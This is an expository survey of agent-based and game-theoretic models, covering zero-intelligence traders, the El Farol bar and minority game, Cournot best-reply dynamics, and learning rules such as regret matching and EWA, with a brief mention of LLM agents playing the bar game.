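The best-known model of this kind came out of a university course on computer trading. After the stock market crash of 1987, which many people blamed on trading programs, Shyam Sunder had students at Carnegie Mellon University trade with one another and then write programs to trade for them. In *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, Sunder (2022) recalls that the students wanted to compete against a program of his. He and Dhananjay Gode wrote one whose strategy was a single line of code.

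The market had six buyers and six sellers. The experimenters gave each buyer a private value for each unit of a good, and each seller a private cost. A buyer's profit was the value minus the price, and a seller's was the price minus the cost. They traded in a *double auction*, in which buyers can call out bids and sellers asking prices at any time, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an ask. Prices could range from $0 to $200, and supply and demand crossed at $82 to $86. Gode and Sunder's program had each seller ask a random price between its cost and $200, and each buyer bid a random price between zero and its value. The program had no memory and did not learn or try to maximise anything.

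Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, compared these programs with business students and with a cruder program that could name any price, even one that would lose money. They measured *allocative efficiency*, the share of the greatest possible total profit that the traders obtained. Across five markets, the students averaged about 98% and the programs that avoided losses about 99%. The unconstrained programs averaged about 78%, and in one market they got less than half. Gode and Sunder did not believe the result at first and spent months looking for errors in their code, but none of the many they found changed it.

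*Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) uses a small market that shows how trading at a loss reduces the total gain. Five buyers value a unit at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The total gain is largest, at 15, when the three buyers with the highest values trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs. Traders who ignore losses will trade all five units, which reduces the total gain to 5 regardless of who trades with whom.

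Avoiding losses does not rule out this bad outcome. If the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on, nobody loses and the total gain is still 5. But random bidding makes this unlikely. If prices can go up to 10, a random bid from the buyer at 10 is high enough to match a random ask from the seller at 1 about 45% of the time, while a bid from the buyer at 2 is high enough less than 3% of the time. The traders with the most to gain therefore tend to trade first, and once they have left, most of the others have nobody they can trade with.

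The auction's rules help as well. A buyer with a low value reduces efficiency only by taking a unit from someone who values it more. Sunder calculates that a market that ignored price and handed out goods at random could waste nearly all the possible gains this way. Giving priority to the highest bid guarantees an average efficiency of at least 75%, even with random traders, and letting sellers make offers too raises this to 81%. Losses are limited because the rivals who often displace the best buyer value the good almost as much, while those who value it much less, and so waste more when they win, seldom do.

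Gode and Sunder concluded that double auctions are efficient largely because of their structure, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence. Critics have disputed this conclusion on several grounds.

Gode and Sunder had reported that prices, as well as profits, came close to equilibrium. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that the price result depended on Gode and Sunder's choice of markets. Random bids and asks can meet only between sellers' costs and buyers' values, and the average price is near equilibrium only if equilibrium lies near the middle of that range. For example, if every seller has a cost of 80, every buyer has a value of 100, and sellers outnumber buyers, competition among the sellers should push the price down to 80. Random traders will instead make every trade above 80.

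Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, add that prices hardly converge even in Gode and Sunder's kind of market. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with the random programs and 1.70 with people. The spread of prices narrows towards the end of each period, when few traders are left, but widens again when the next period begins. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) notes that individual profits were also further from their equilibrium levels with the random programs than with people, as Gode and Sunder had reported.

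A little learning fixes most of this. Cliff and Bruten's traders each keep a profit margin. A seller raises it when a trade shows that buyers would have paid more, and lowers it when rivals undercut the price. These traders' prices came much closer to those of human traders. Gjerstad and Shachat tested a program that uses past trades to estimate how likely each price is to be accepted, then picks the one with the highest expected profit. Its typical standard deviation was 1.74, almost the same as people's. Such programs can also do better than people. Cliff (2008), in *Market-Based Systems*, reports that when IBM researchers put people and learning programs in the same markets in 2001, Cliff and Bruten's programs averaged 103% of their expected profit, while the people averaged 88%.

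Gjerstad and Shachat's deeper objection is about the ban on losses, which Gode and Sunder called a budget constraint and treated as part of the market's rules. A market can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but not from bidding more than the good is worth to her, because the market has no information about that value and no need for it. Refusing to trade at a loss is therefore a property of the trader, which economists call individual rationality. Since the programs without it did badly, the traders' behaviour matters after all.

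This objection seems right, and Sunder concedes much of it in a 2022 account that refers to "quite weak forms of individual rationality". The result is still surprising, because traders who do no more than avoid losses obtain almost all the possible gains in this kind of auction, and economists had long thought this required everyone to maximise.

Random traders also help isolate the effects of a market's rules. If a government caps a price slightly above its equilibrium level, standard theory predicts no effect, yet in laboratory markets such caps pull early prices down. *Double Auction Dynamics* (Gode and Sunder, 2003) reproduced this with random traders. A cap of 47 lowered the average price from 46.5 to 45.0, because it removed the highest bids and asks and left the low ones. Random traders have no strategies, so the effect can occur without people changing theirs, which is how some economists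 had explained it. The model could not reproduce two other laboratory effects, because its traders have no memory and all bargain alike. In the laboratory, prices jump briefly after a cap is removed because traders remember the cap, and a side that bargained better than the other before the cap still does so under it.

### Results that come from the program

Gode and Sunder's result also depended on a rule that few readers had noticed. After every trade, their program cancelled all outstanding bids and asks, which they described as a simplification. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, simulated a similar market of 200 random traders 500 times with this rule and 500 times without it. Average efficiency was 91% with the rule and 50% without it. The lowest efficiency in any run with the rule (76%) was higher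 than the highest without it (68%).

The reason is that cancelling the offers gives everyone still in the market another chance to name a price. In LiCalzi and colleagues' version without cancellation, each trader gets only one random try, and a buyer who bids too low is stuck with that bid. They found that cancelling offers only some of the time works about as well. So random traders need a chance to revise their prices, which the programmers had built in without presenting it as an assumption about behaviour.

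The order in which agents act can matter just as much. Axtell and Farmer describe three common schemes. In the first, every agent acts once per round, in an order the program shuffles. In the second, the program repeatedly picks an agent at random, so in a large population about 37% of agents get no turn in a given round while others get several. The third gives each agent its own random timetable. The choice of scheme changes the results of some models, but modellers have little basis for choosing because they have almost no data on how often people reconsider their decisions.

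The best-known case is about cooperation. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May placed players on a grid and had each play the prisoner's dilemma with its eight neighbours and with itself. A cooperator earns 1 from each cooperator it meets, a defector earns somewhat more, and nobody earns anything from a defector. Everyone then simultaneously copies the highest scorer among themselves and their neighbours. When a defector earns 1.9 from each cooperator, cooperators and defectors coexist in elaborate, constantly changing patterns. This seemed to show that living among neighbours could sustain cooperation without memory or foresight.

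In 1993 Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance updated the players one at a time instead, and defection took over. The scores along a straight border between cooperators and defectors show why timing matters. A cooperator on the border plays six cooperators, counting itself, and scores 6. A defector there plays three cooperators and scores 5.7. If all the defectors on the border update at once, they all become cooperators, and the border stays straight as it advances.

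If only one of them updates, it becomes a lone cooperator jutting out among the defectors. The defectors on either side of it now have four cooperating neighbours and score 7.6, while the highest-scoring cooperator among its neighbours scores 7, so at its next turn it goes back to defecting. Meanwhile, a defector at the corner of a block has five cooperating neighbours and scores 9.5, more than the 9 scored by a cooperator surrounded entirely by cooperators, so defection continues to spread from the corners.

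Nowak and May, with Sebastian Bonhoeffer, replied in 1994 that cooperators can also survive when players update one at a time, provided that the payoff for defecting is somewhat lower. For example, if a defector scores 1.1 against each cooperator, a lone defector scores 8.8 in total, but each of its neighbours can see a cooperator who scores 9, so none of them will copy the defector, whatever the order of updating. Axtell and Farmer's statement that any departure from simultaneous updating made cooperation unravel fits the payoffs at which Nowak and May's patterns appeared, but it is too strong as a general claim about neighbours and cooperation.

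Axtell and Farmer advise modellers to avoid perfectly simultaneous updating, because it can create such artefacts and because people do not all act at the same instant. This is sensible for neighbours who copy one another, but less so for commuters, who choose a road each morning before they can see what the others have chosen. A model that updated commuters one by one, with each driver seeing the latest queues, would give them information that real drivers lack.

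## One problem solved both ways: the bar with sixty seats

In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1994) posed a problem based on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that had Irish music on Thursday nights. Each week 100 people independently decide whether to go. Like commuters, they must choose before they can see what others have chosen. The evening is enjoyable if at most 60 of them come and unpleasant if more do. (Arthur does not settle the case of exactly 60.) They know only how many people came in previous weeks. The problem is to work out how attendance will behave.

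### The bar as a game

A game theorist starts with payoffs. Suppose an evening at home is worth 0, an uncrowded evening at the bar +1 and a crowded one −1. If exactly 60 people go, nobody can gain by changing their choice. Each of the 60 gets 1 and would get 0 at home. Each of the other 40 gets 0 and would get −1 by going, because a 61st person would make the bar crowded. If fewer than 60 go, anyone at home can gain by going, and if more than 60 go, anyone at the bar can gain by leaving. So any set of exactly 60 people is an equilibrium, and there are 100!/(60! × 40!), or about 1.4 × 10²⁸, such sets.

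These equilibria give the group its largest possible total gain, 60 a week. But the same 60 people get all of it, and no one can work out from the situation whether they are one of the 60.

In another equilibrium, each person goes with the same probability p. People leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same to them, so a visit must be worth 0 on average. A visitor must therefore find the bar uncrowded exactly half the time. For someone who goes, the bar is uncrowded if at most 59 of the other 99 people come, which has probability one half when p is about 0.6007. Attendance then averages 100p, or about 60.1, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6007 × 0.3993), or about 4.9, so attendance is between 55 and 65 on about three nights in four.

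A visitor's expected gain is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0. So 100 fully rational people get no more out of the bar than if it closed, although 60 of them could have had a good evening every week. The bar is uncrowded on about 53% of nights, but a person who goes finds it uncrowded only 50% of the time, because going adds one to the crowd.

Other equilibria lie in between. For example, 59 people might always go while each of the other 41 has a 1.7% chance of going. The regulars then gain about 0.69 a week each, and the others gain nothing.

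### The bar as a simulation

Arthur thought nobody could reason their way to a solution. If everyone used the same forecasting rule, the forecast would always be wrong, because nobody would go if it predicted more than 60 people and all 100 would go if it predicted 60 or fewer. People's expectations therefore have to differ, and no one can deduce which rule to use without knowing which rules the others use.

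This argument has two gaps. Zambrano (2004), in *The Interplay Between Analytics and Computation in the Study of Congestion Externalities*, points out that it rules out only forecasts of an exact number. Everyone can instead believe that attendance will vary around 60 with the probabilities calculated above. Going and staying at home are then equally good, and if each person goes with probability 0.6, the belief is correct. But people who are indifferent have no reason to choose 0.6 over any other probability.

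The argument also assumes that people ignore their own effect on attendance, as Zambrano notes they do in Arthur's model. Suppose everyone forecasts an attendance of exactly 60. If people only compare the forecast with the number of seats, all 100 go. But if 40 stay home because each realises that going would raise attendance to 61, the forecast comes true.

Arthur instead had people reason *inductively*, by looking for patterns, keeping several hypotheses in mind and acting on whichever has worked best. In his simulation, each person holds a set of *predictors*, rules that turn past attendance into a forecast. If attendance over the last five weeks was 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35, the predictor "the same as last week" gives 35, "the same as five weeks ago" gives 76, and "last week's figure mirrored around 50" gives 65. After each week, people update the error record of every predictor they hold,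 including those they did not use. The new record is λ times the old one plus (1 − λ) times the latest error, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly people forget.

Suppose λ is 0.75 and one person holds only the first two of these predictors, with records of 14 and 18. She trusts last week's figure, expects 35 people and goes. If 70 people turn up, her predictors have missed by 35 and 6. Their records become 0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 35 = 19.25 and 0.75 × 18 + 0.25 × 6 = 15, so next week she will use the attendance from five weeks earlier. That figure was 40, so she will go again.

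Arthur created several dozen kinds of predictor and gave each of the 100 people 6, 12 or 23 of them at random. After that, the simulation involved no randomness. Attendance swung widely from week to week, but it averaged 60 whichever predictors he used. Regular cycles did not last, because people who used a cycle to predict a crowd stayed at home, which broke the cycle. About 40% of the predictors in use forecast more than 60 people and about 60% forecast fewer, although individuals kept changing predictors. Arthur compared this to a forest that keeps its outline while its trees change.

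He explained the average with an example. If 70% of the predictors in use kept forecasting a crowd, only about 30 people would come each week. Predictors that forecast about 30 would then build up good records, more people would use them, and attendance would rise again.

Zambrano ran Arthur's original program for 10,000 simulated weeks. Attendance had a median of 60 and a mean of 59.07, but its standard deviation was 12.8. It crossed the median 7,901 times, whereas the same figures in random order would have crossed it about 5,000 times. So a crowded week was usually followed by a quiet one, much as yesterday's faster road becomes slow when all the commuters switch to it.

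| | The same 60 people go | Everyone goes with probability 0.6 | Arthur's predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attendance | 60 | 60.1 | 59.1 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 4.9 | 12.8 |
| Average weekly gain per person | 0.6 | 0 | slightly below 0 |

The last entry is a rough estimate based on the size of the swings in attendance. Wide swings reduce overall enjoyment because more people have a bad evening on a crowded night than have a good one on a quiet night.

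Zambrano argues that the simulation nevertheless arrives at the game's equilibria. He shows that people who use their most accurate predictor are in effect making best replies to beliefs based on past attendance, with recent weeks counting for more. From this he derives that attendance approaches an equilibrium pattern in the long run, with a median of 60 and a mean within 1 of it. The simulated attendance fits this median and mean well, but it varies more than the equilibria allow. People in his equilibria choose independently, so the attendance of 100 people cannot have a standard deviation above 5. Arthur's people all read the same attendance figures with similar rules, so many of them go or stay away together.

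The average of 60 is also less impressive than it looks, because people can reach it without learning anything. *Shedding light on El Farol*, by Challet, Marsili and Ottino, points out that a predictor chosen at random from all possible predictors will forecast an uncrowded bar about 60% of the time, so people who follow such predictors mechanically will fill about 60 seats on average. The paper concludes that the real test of a population is how far it can reduce the swings in attendance.

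They also object to scoring predictors by accuracy. If 59 people come, a forecast of 61 is nearly right but keeps its user at home, while a forecast of 5 is far off but sends its user to an enjoyable evening. In their version, a predictor scores points when it leads its user to the right choice.

### The minority game

To study the swings, Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang reduced the bar to a simpler problem in 1997. In the *minority game*, an odd number N of agents each choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. In the easiest form to analyse, agent i's choice aᵢ is either +1 or −1, A is the sum of the choices, and agent i's payoff is −aᵢA. Suppose 45 of 101 agents choose +1 and 56 choose −1. Then A is −11, so each of the 45 gains 11 and each of the 56 loses 11, for a total payoff of −121. The total is always −A², so the group does best when it divides almost evenly.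 The average of A², written σ², measures how badly the agents coordinate. If each agent chooses by tossing a coin, σ² equals N.

Before choosing, all the agents see the same signal, which has P possible values. In the original game, the signal is the record of which side won the last M rounds, so P = 2ᴹ. A strategy is a table that lists a choice for every signal. If agents remember three rounds, there are 8 signals and 2⁸ = 256 possible strategies. Each agent receives a few strategies at random, usually two. It keeps score of how well each would have done and plays the one with the highest score.

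The signal has no direct effect on payoffs and carries information only because agents react to it. Yeung and Zhang (2008), in *Minority Games*, report that the swings hardly change if a random signal replaces the true record, as long as everyone sees the same signal.

In 1999 Robert Savit, Radu Manuca and Rick Riolo found that σ²/N depends only on the ratio of the number of signals to the number of agents, α = P/N. When α is large, there are too many signals for anyone to learn which strategy is better, and the agents do little better than coin-tossers. As α falls, their advantage over coin-tossers grows, and with two strategies each, they coordinate best near a critical value, α = 0.3374. Below it σ²/N rises steeply, roughly in proportion to 1/α, and the agents eventually do much worse than coin-tossers. Moro's *The Minority Game* puts the best value nearer one half, based on simulations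 with a few hundred agents. At the theoretical value, 100 people do best with about 34 signals, or roughly a five-week memory.

Coordination fails at low α because there are so few signals that many agents hold strategies giving the same advice. Suppose +1 wins after a particular signal. Every strategy that recommends +1 after that signal gains points, so the next time the signal appears, a crowd of agents chooses +1 and −1 wins. The winning side after each signal then alternates from one appearance to the next.

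If choosing a side stands for buying or selling, the critical value also separates two kinds of market. Above it, one side is still more likely to win after some signals, so an observer could use the signal to predict the result. Below it, the agents have removed this predictability, and both sides are equally likely to win after every signal, even though the swings are largest there.

### Counting one's own effect

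*Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, a 1999 analysis by Marsili, Challet and Zecchina for an unlimited number of agents, attributes the large swings to minority-game agents ignoring their *market impact*, the effect of their own choice on the total A. Nash players take this effect into account. The paper does not attribute the swings to the fact that minority-game agents learn from experience while Nash players are supposed to deduce their best choices.

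Suppose 51 agents choose +1 and 50 choose −1. An agent on the larger side loses 1 and thinks a strategy recommending −1 would have won. But if she had followed that strategy, −1 would have had 51 agents and she would still have lost 1. Marsili and colleagues call agents who make this mistake *naive*, and those who credit each strategy with what it would have earned, allowing for the change in A that following it would have caused, *sophisticated*.

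On average, the mistake makes an unused strategy look exactly 1 per round better than it would prove in use. If an agent plays a, the total is whatever the others produce plus a, so her payoff always includes −a × a = −1, a loss caused by her own choice. An unused strategy carries no such penalty on average, because the action it recommends matches her actual choice about half the time. Naive agents therefore keep switching to strategies that become worse as soon as they adopt them. Marsili and colleagues compare this to Murphy's law and suggest that such agents' rationality may be bounded "below the level of common sense".

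To find out how much the mistake matters, they gave a bonus of η (eta) in each round to the strategy that an agent had just played. With η = 0 the agents are naive, and with η = 1 the bonus cancels the self-inflicted loss. To apply the bonus, an agent only needs to know which strategy she played.

With η = 0, learning moves the population towards the state in which the signal predicts as little as possible. Learning does not directly reduce the swings, which come from both the remaining predictable pattern and agents switching strategies. Naive agents remove the pattern but keep switching.

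With η = 1, learning reduces σ² itself. Each agent eventually sticks to one strategy, and the population settles at or very close to a Nash equilibrium. There are a huge number of these equilibria, and the agents' initial opinions of their strategies determine which one they reach. Adding agents now always makes the swings smaller.

Sophisticated agents also coordinate better when each has more strategies, but naive agents do so only up to a point. Each extra strategy raises the critical value of α by about a half, which can put the naive population on the crowded side, where extra strategies push the swings up towards the coin-tossing level. As long as the signal still predicts something, each agent has a reason to consider more strategies, but when they all do so they end up worse off. Marsili and colleagues liken this to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource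 by each taking a little more.

Between η = 0 and η = 1, the outcome depends on α. When there are few agents for each signal, so that α is above the critical value, the swings shrink gradually as η increases. When there are many, any bonus above zero immediately reduces σ²/N substantially. The drop can be a factor of hundreds or more if the naive agents were acting together as a crowd.

De Martino and Marsili explain in *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* why one agent's effect can matter so much in a large population. If there are 10,000 agents and 10,000 signals, A is typically about 100 in size, and each agent contributes only 1. But A is positive after some signals and negative after others, so when an agent averages a strategy's results over all 10,000 signals, these mostly cancel and leave about 100/√10,000 = 1. Her own effect always has the same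 sign, so it does not cancel, and it is about as large as the rest of the average.

The change is sudden for a separate reason. When α is low, many combinations of choices leave the signal with no predictive value, and naive agents have no reason to prefer one of these to another. Even a tiny bonus therefore pushes them towards the corners, where each agent sticks to one strategy. In the simplest case, a game with no signal at all, De Martino and Marsili report that σ² for naive agents is of the order of N, or even N². With any positive bonus, each agent eventually settles on one side and σ² falls to 1, the lowest value possible with an odd number of agents. At El Farol, the equivalent would be 60 regulars and 40 people who never go.

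This result qualifies the usual assumption that a member of a large crowd can ignore their own effect on it. Economists call this assumption *price taking*, and mean field games rely on something similar. Competition for an uncrowded place makes the alternatives almost equally good, so one person's small effect can decide which is better. At the commuters' equilibrium, for example, drivers stay on their own road only because switching would add a second or so to the travel time on the other.

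The conclusion that inductive reasoning is not to blame holds only within the model's limits. The Nash players have the same two or three random strategies as everyone else. If they could use any strategy, there would be equilibria in which the sides differ by a single agent after every signal. Marsili and colleagues doubt that any real agent could deduce an equilibrium even in the restricted game. Their solution is exact only for η = 0. For positive η they rely on an approximation and on simulations, which largely agree.

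The bonus does benefit the individual who adopts it. If the others' behaviour is steady, her average payoff rises as her η goes from 0 to 1. Above 1, she overrates whatever she is already doing and can get stuck with a strategy that isn't her best.

### Later versions of the bar

Researchers have since changed almost every part of the set-up. In one version, agents play the minority game only if they expect to beat a fixed return. Near the critical point, the size of A then changes in bursts and is occasionally extreme, like price movements in real markets. De Martino and Marsili add that this behaviour disappears once agents account for their own impact, so if the model is right about markets, real traders must not fully account for theirs.

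Neil Johnson and colleagues gave every agent the same table, which records the side that won the last time each signal appeared. Agents differ only in how likely they are to follow the table, and those who lose too often change that probability. Yeung and Zhang report that when a win adds as much to an agent's score as a loss subtracts, the population splits into agents who almost always follow the table and agents who almost always do the opposite. When a win adds 3% less than a loss subtracts, most agents end up following the table about half the time.

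The Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem, named after the city's cheap lunch places, has as many restaurants as customers, and each restaurant can serve one person. In a strict version, customers who choose the same restaurant all go hungry, so only about 37% eat if everyone chooses at random. Learning rules raise this share to between 50% and 80%.

Some recent versions use language models as the customers. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), Takata and colleagues let 20 of them move around and talk to one another. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that these agents formed groups and that attendance hovered slightly above the bar's capacity. Takata and colleagues concluded that the models had not completely solved the problem but had "behaved more like humans".

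Even fully rational agents can overcrowd a bar. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) describes a bar that is too full at 70% attendance, where the payoff is 10 for an uncrowded evening, −2 for a crowded one and 1 for staying home. If everyone goes with the same equilibrium probability, going and staying home must have the same expected payoff. The chance q of an uncrowded evening therefore satisfies 10q − 2(1 − q) = 1, which gives q = 1/4, so fully rational visitors would find this bar overcrowded three times out of four.

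In all these versions the bar makes no decisions. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) makes it a player. Each week the bar sets a price, aiming for the highest long-run profit while staying solvent and neither too empty nor too full. Customers know the price and whom they met on their own visits, but not the attendance on nights they missed, so they may get a biased picture of how crowded the bar usually is. The bar and its customers both learn. Raising prices when it expects a crowd could help the bar bring attendance closer to the best level, but it might also overcharge and keep too many people away. The paper does not prove that this joint learning converges, and it does not test the model on data.

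In the original game, charging for entry could raise the group's total gain from 0 to about 48 out of a possible 60, though the bar would keep all of the gain. Suppose entry to the sixty-seat bar costs c and everyone again goes with the same probability. Visitors must still gain nothing on average, so the chance of an uncrowded evening must be (1 + c)/2. With c = 0.96 that chance is 98%, which requires each person to go half the time. About 50 people come, and the bar takes about 48 a night, close to the most it can earn in this kind of equilibrium. Since customers gain nothing at any price, the bar's takings are the group's entire gain, and the price that earns the most is also the most efficient. There is no danger of overcharging here, because everyone values the evening equally.

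## Whether agents that learn reach equilibrium

Some agents in the minority game settle at a Nash equilibrium, while others keep fluctuating around it. If simple learners always settled there, game theory and agent-based modelling would agree in the long run, and a simulation would add only a description of how agents reach equilibrium. Economists have long known that learners may never reach it. Their standard example is a market with a few producers, which Cournot studied in 1838.

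### Firms that react to last year's output

Suppose a few firms make the same product at the same constant cost per unit. If they make Q units in total, the price exceeds that cost by 120 − Q. A firm that makes q units while its rivals make R earns a profit of (120 − R − q) × q. Its best reply, the output that earns the most, is q = 60 − R/2. At the Nash equilibrium each of N firms makes 120/(N + 1) units, which is 40 for two firms, 30 for three and 24 for four.

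Now suppose every firm expects its rivals to repeat last year's output and chooses its best reply. If each firm made d units more than its equilibrium output last year, its rivals together made (N − 1)d too many, so this year it makes (N − 1)d/2 too few. The deviation is therefore multiplied by −(N − 1)/2 each year. In the table, all firms start one unit above equilibrium.

| Year | Output of each of two firms | Output of each of three firms | Output of each of four firms |
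|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 31 | 25 |
| 2 | 39.5 | 29 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 40.3 | 31 | 26.3 |
| 4 | 39.9 | 29 | 20.6 |
| 9 | 40.0 | 31 | 49.6 |
| 10 | 40.0 | 29 | 0 |
| 11 | 40.0 | 31 | 60 |
| 12 | 40.0 | 29 | 0 |

With two firms, output converges to equilibrium, and with three it oscillates forever. With four firms, the overshoot grows each year until, in the tenth, none of them makes anything. The next year each firm expects to have the market to itself and makes 60 units, as a monopolist would. Their combined 240 units sell at a loss, so all four firms stop again. R. D. Theocharis published the result in 1960, about twenty years after Tord Palander had published it in a Swedish journal.

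Firms would surely notice a two-year cycle. Puu (2006), in *Rational Expectations and the Cournot-Theocharis Problem*, worked out what happens if they do. When all four firms reply to the output of two years ago, each makes 0, 60, 60, 0, 0, 60, 60, 0 and so on, which is a four-year cycle. If they learn that cycle, they produce an eight-year one. Puu proved that the equilibrium is the only repeating pattern firms can learn without destroying it. Puu's conclusion that rational expectations are untenable in such markets goes too far, because firms with rational expectations would make 24 units each from the start and their forecasts would be correct. But firms could not reach that output by extrapolating their own history.

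The explosion also depends on all the firms moving at once. If the four firms take turns, starting from 25 units each, the first cuts its output to 22.5, the others move to 23.8, 24.4 and 24.7, and later rounds bring them all to 24. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*, explain that this is a *potential game*, in which a single quantity rises whenever any one player improves their own payoff. Players who improve one at a time therefore move towards an equilibrium. Braess's road network is also a potential game, except that the quantity falls when a driver shortens their own trip. Four firms that move at once also settle if each goes less than 80% of the way to its best reply.

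Liu and colleagues also proved that when firms have different costs, simultaneous best replies lead either to the equilibrium or to a two-period cycle. This holds only if price falls linearly as output rises. *Learning in Markets* (2021) shows that even a market with two firms can be unstable if buyers spend a fixed total sum whatever the price. The equilibrium is then unstable when one firm's unit cost is more than about 5.8 times the other's.

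People do not behave like the four firms in the table. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2002), in *Stability of the Cournot process*, ran laboratory markets with four firms and found no sign of the predicted explosion. They also found no difference between a market in which best replies should diverge and one in which inertia should make them converge. Best reply to the last round is therefore a poor model of people, one reason to consider more patient rules.

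### Four learning rules

Suppose Ann and Bob have played ten rounds of Chicken. Ann gave way every time, while Bob gave way in seven rounds and pressed on in three. Ann earned 7 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 27, and would have earned 7 × 4 = 28 by always pressing on. The table shows how she would use this experience under four common rules. In the formulas, uᵢ is what action i earns against the opponent's play, and xᵢ is the probability of choosing action i.

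| Rule | What the agent does | Formula | Ann's next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | Treats the opponent's past frequencies as a forecast and makes the best reply | Choose the i with the highest Σⱼ π(i, j)fⱼ, where fⱼ is the share of rounds in which the opponent played j and π(i, j) is the payoff | Presses on for certain |
| Replicator dynamics | Shifts probability towards actions that do better than average | xᵢ rises by δxᵢ(uᵢ − ū), where ū is the average payoff and δ is the step size | If she was undecided and δ = 0.1, pressing on goes from 50% to 50.25% |
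| Experience-weighted attraction (EWA) | Keeps a fading score for each action and favours high scores | Qᵢ becomes (1 − α)Qᵢ + uᵢ, and xᵢ = exp(βQᵢ)/Σₖ exp(βQₖ) | If she forgets nothing (α = 0) and β = 1, presses on with probability 73% |
| Regret matching | Switches in proportion to what switching would have gained in the past | Go from j to k with probability R/μ, where R is the average gain from having played k whenever she played j (zero if negative) and μ is a large constant | If μ = 10, switches with probability 1% |

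Biologists use replicator dynamics to describe how successful types spread through a population. Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho designed EWA to combine several older rules. Their full version can give less weight to actions the player did not take, and it fits people's behaviour in laboratory games fairly well. The table shows a simpler version that gives all actions full weight.

### Where learning works

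Fictitious play leads to equilibrium in potential games and in two-player zero-sum games. Julia Robinson proved the second result in 1951, but it covers only how often players make each move. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who uses fictitious play chooses rock many times in a row, then paper, then scissors. The frequencies approach one third each, as in the equilibrium, but an opponent who knew the rule could win almost every round. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a similar game that is not zero-sum, in which the runs grow exponentially longer, so even the frequencies never settle.

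*A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) lists other classes of games in which researchers have proved convergence. In one class, players can find the equilibrium by repeatedly crossing out actions that are worse than another action whatever the other players do, as drivers can once the shortcut opens in Braess's network.

Even in a potential game, learners can overshoot. *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) analyses a large population that uses EWA to choose between two roads. The model can be applied to the commuters, who are at equilibrium when three quarters of them take the bridge. If they forget nothing, traffic settles only if each extra minute on a road lowers the odds of choosing it the next day by less than about 23%. Drivers who respond more sharply keep overshooting, and a sharp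 enough response makes traffic chaotic. If they forget more than two thirds of their experience each day, a very sharp response makes traffic alternate regularly between two patterns from day to day, much as it did when all the drivers took yesterday's quicker road.

Regret matching is guaranteed to converge in every finite game, but to a weaker kind of equilibrium called a *correlated equilibrium*. This is a lottery over combinations of actions that every player knows. If a mediator drew a combination from it and privately told each player their own action, no player could gain by disobeying while the others obeyed.

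In Chicken, suppose the mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: only Ann gives way, only Bob gives way, or both do. If the mediator tells Ann to press on, she knows that Bob will give way, so she earns 4 by obeying and 3 by disobeying. If the mediator tells her to give way, Bob is equally likely to give way or press on, so she averages 2.5 by obeying and 2 by disobeying. Both players therefore obey, and they average 3 each. In the Nash equilibrium where each gives way with probability two thirds, they average only 2.67. No Nash equilibrium can produce the mediator's lottery, because players in a Nash equilibrium choose independently.

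Hart and Mas-Colell proved in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* that if everyone uses regret matching, the frequencies of the combinations they play approach the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. The players need no mediator because they coordinate through the history they have all seen. But the set of correlated equilibria is often large, and the theorem doesn't identify where in the set the frequencies will end up, or imply that the players will ever stop changing their actions. A game theorist who predicts a Nash equilibrium and a modeller who simulates regret matching may therefore still disagree about long-run behaviour.

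### Games drawn at random

Proofs about special classes of games don't show how common those classes are. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied this question using random games. They gave two players 50 possible moves each, drew the payoffs from a bell curve, and had both players learn by EWA. They varied how much the players forgot and how correlated their payoffs were. A correlation of −1 means one player's gain is the other's loss, and 0 means the payoffs are unrelated.

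When the correlation between the players' payoffs was near −1 and their memories were short, their strategies settled. When payoffs were less opposed and memories were long, strategies often followed a cycle or became chaotic, varying too irregularly to forecast from past play. In one chaotic run, the probability of a move fell as low as 10⁻⁷² between periods in which the player used it often. Total payoffs changed little for long stretches and then fluctuated sharply, as prices do in financial markets. Galla and Farmer conjectured that players cannot learn some games by any method, because play is too irregular for past data to help.

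Play in these simulations can settle without reaching a Nash equilibrium. With α = 1 and β = 0.01, a player bases each choice on a single round and barely responds to it. She chooses all 50 moves about equally often, whatever their payoffs, and this behaviour is stable but may be far from a Nash equilibrium. Play becomes unstable when players respond strongly to a long record of past rounds, which is how one might expect a sensible person to learn.

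Learning is less likely to settle when a game has more players. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, calculated that when payoffs are unrelated and the number of moves is very large, learning settles at a unique point only if α/β exceeds √(e(p − 1)), where p is the number of players and e is about 2.718. The threshold is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16 for a hundred. Players in a large group therefore settle only if they are very forgetful or respond very weakly to payoffs. Simulations with up to five players roughly agree with the calculation. Larger games are hard to simulate because a game with ten players and ten moves each has 10¹¹ payoffs.

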